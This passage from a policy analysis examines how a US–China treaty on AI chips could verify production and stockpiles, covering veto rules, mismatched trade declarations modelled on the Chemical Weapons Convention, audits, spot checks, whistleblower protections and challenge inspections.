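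The draft does not say who would order an untrackable plant to stop making AI chips, or how much time the plant would have to comply. Production could resume once the technical body declared the tracking acceptable, but either Council member can veto that body's decisions. The United States could therefore apparently keep an SMIC plant closed, and China could keep a TSMC plant closed. Fear of retaliation might restrain them both, or one of them might use its veto as leverage in an unrelated dispute. Negotiators could lower this risk by agreeing in advance on a list of tracking measures and letting a plant restart automatically once it had installed them.

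Such a list would belong in the annexes, which have not been written, along with the definition of an AI chip, the stages of production to monitor and the equipment to control. These details matter to companies. If an annex covered only the stacking of HBM, inspectors would need access to a few of SK Hynix's production lines, but if it covered every plant that could make the memory inside a stack, they might need access to most of the company's fabs.

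The draft is more specific about chips already in data centers. Members would have to register the location, type and quantity of each large cluster, with serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days. They would also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. An annex on production could start from these rules.

### Doubts on both sides

Chinese officials have good reason to doubt reports from TSMC, Samsung and ASML, which have usually done what Washington wanted. They might suspect, for example, that the US government had asked TSMC to leave out an order for a secret military data center. Letting China choose which of TSMC's records to inspect would reassure it more than a promise from the company. Taiwan probably wouldn't admit Chinese officials to its fabs, so inspectors from a neutral country might have to examine the records on China's behalf.

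The other members would have similar doubts about Huawei, SMIC and CXMT, which share a home government and could coordinate their reports. Chinese companies should at least fill in the same forms as their foreign competitors. The US Congress would be unlikely to let Beijing see Nvidia's order data in return for a single national total from China.

Suppliers outside China could provide a partial check. Al Ramiah and colleagues would track both machines and materials, such as the chemicals and gases that fabs consume. Records of blank wafer sales would also help. Suppose a Chinese fab bought 120,000 blank wafers in a quarter and reported using 110,000 for all its products. If tests and breakage account for another 6,000, 4,000 are missing. At 64 large dies per wafer and a 40 percent yield, those could have produced about 102,000 working dies. The missing blanks might be in a warehouse, where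 an inspector could count them. But China also makes its own blank wafers, so foreign sales records would show only the minimum that the fab had.

China's first declaration could also be awkward because Beijing would have to include chips that Chinese companies were never supposed to own. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million of Nvidia's H100 accelerators into the country. Beijing would be more likely to declare them if the United States promised not to punish the owners of chips declared at the start.

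### How a false report could come to light

Trade declarations under the CWC provide a large-scale test of whether reports from a seller and a buyer will match. When one member exports certain chemicals to another, both declare the trade and the OPCW compares their figures. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) reports that 581 of the 817 transfers large enough to compare in the 2019 declarations, or 71 percent, did not match. A November 2025 OPCW report still had a section on the problem (OPCW, 2025).

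Many of these mismatches have ordinary causes. OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) mentions officials who confuse liters with kilograms, or read "1,500 tonnes" as one and a half tonnes. If a shipment leaves in December and arrives in January, the two countries declare it in different years. Some countries apply the reporting threshold to each company separately and others to the national total, so in one example the exporting country declares 1.2 tonnes and the importing country declares 2.6. OPCW (2017) found that differences in national rules were among the most common causes. According to the WTO, OPCW members also lacked a shared understanding of "import" and "export," and in 2008 they adopted a common definition for these reports.

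With so many honest mismatches, the dishonest ones are hard to find. Suppose 2 of every 100 memory deliveries involve a false report, and every false report causes a mismatch. If 71 percent of the honest deliveries also fail to match, the treaty body will have about 72 cases to investigate, and fewer than 3 percent of them will involve cheating. If only 5 percent of honest deliveries fail to match, it will have about seven cases, and 29 percent of them will involve cheating.

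Chipmakers should be able to get much closer to 5 percent than the chemical trade has, because a few companies make nearly all the HBM and keep precise electronic records. But the Taiwanese and South Korean statutes would have to use the same form, units and delivery dates, and be clearer about failed dies than the American foundry rule.

Auditors could then examine the mismatches and a random sample of everything else. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS accredit outside auditors, since its budget and technology are inadequate. An auditor would follow a chip through contracts, shipping papers and warehouse receipts. Avellar and Grunewald expect such checks to work mainly against people of low or moderate skill, because documents are easy to forge. A treaty body would have to choose and pay the auditors itself, or the auditors would depend on the companies they were auditing.

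Small samples would often miss a single bad customer. If an auditor picked 50 of TSMC's 534 customers at random each quarter, the chance of picking a particular front company would be 9 percent in any one quarter and about 55 percent over two years. Even if the auditor picked the company, its papers might look as ordinary as Sophgo's did in 2023. Auditing every new customer that orders large dies would make more sense.

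Physical inspection is harder to fool, but people have allegedly tried. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors accused three men connected with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. Prosecutors say the men showed inspectors dummy servers with the right labels and serial numbers, and that one posed as an assistant from a law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of everyone they meet and make sure the equipment works.

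They also suggest asking owners to send in particular chips at 24 to 48 hours' notice. If 0.5 percent of a large stock had gone missing, 300 random requests would have a 78 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. The treaty body would need the serial numbers of all the chips, which the designers and packaging companies could supply. But this method can detect a missing chip only if someone has declared it. It would not have found the 16,000 accelerators in the earlier example, because the foundry left their dies out of its report.

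In the 1980s, the IAEA concentrated on inspecting the sites that governments had declared, and it missed Iraq's secret weapons program. It later began to consider everything it knew about a country's nuclear activities. A treaty body for chips should likewise look at electricity use, equipment purchases and payments. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include financial intelligence, even though an order worth $500 million leaves traces in bank records.

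Employees may be the best source on whether a company's report is false when it agrees with all the others. Five of the eight proposals would protect whistleblowers, and Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective. The draft by Scher and colleagues specifically covers people who reveal false declarations, including suppliers' staff. It would cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevented them from speaking, ban retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. Engineers in South Korea and Taiwan could still risk prison unless those countries also exempted these disclosures from their technology secrecy laws.

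The chance that someone will speak up depends on how many people know. If 50 employees know about a false report and each has a 1 percent chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 39 percent. With ten employees, it is less than 10 percent. TSMC's limits on who may see a customer's data protect trade secrets but would also help conceal a fraud. A worker at SMIC might not be able to leave China to claim asylum.

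A conspiracy between TSMC and all three memory makers would probably involve too many people and governments to last. Collusion would be most likely to last within one company, such as Samsung, or one country, such as China. The United States may be able to arrange matching false reports from Intel and Micron once Micron makes more of its memory domestically.

In these cases a treaty body would need to send inspectors at short notice. The 2025 draft allows challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if every Council member consents. China could therefore block an inspection of SMIC, and the United States could block one of Intel. The CWC has a better rule, though no member is known to have used it: a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it within 12 hours. Under that rule, either country on a council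 of two could send inspectors to the other.
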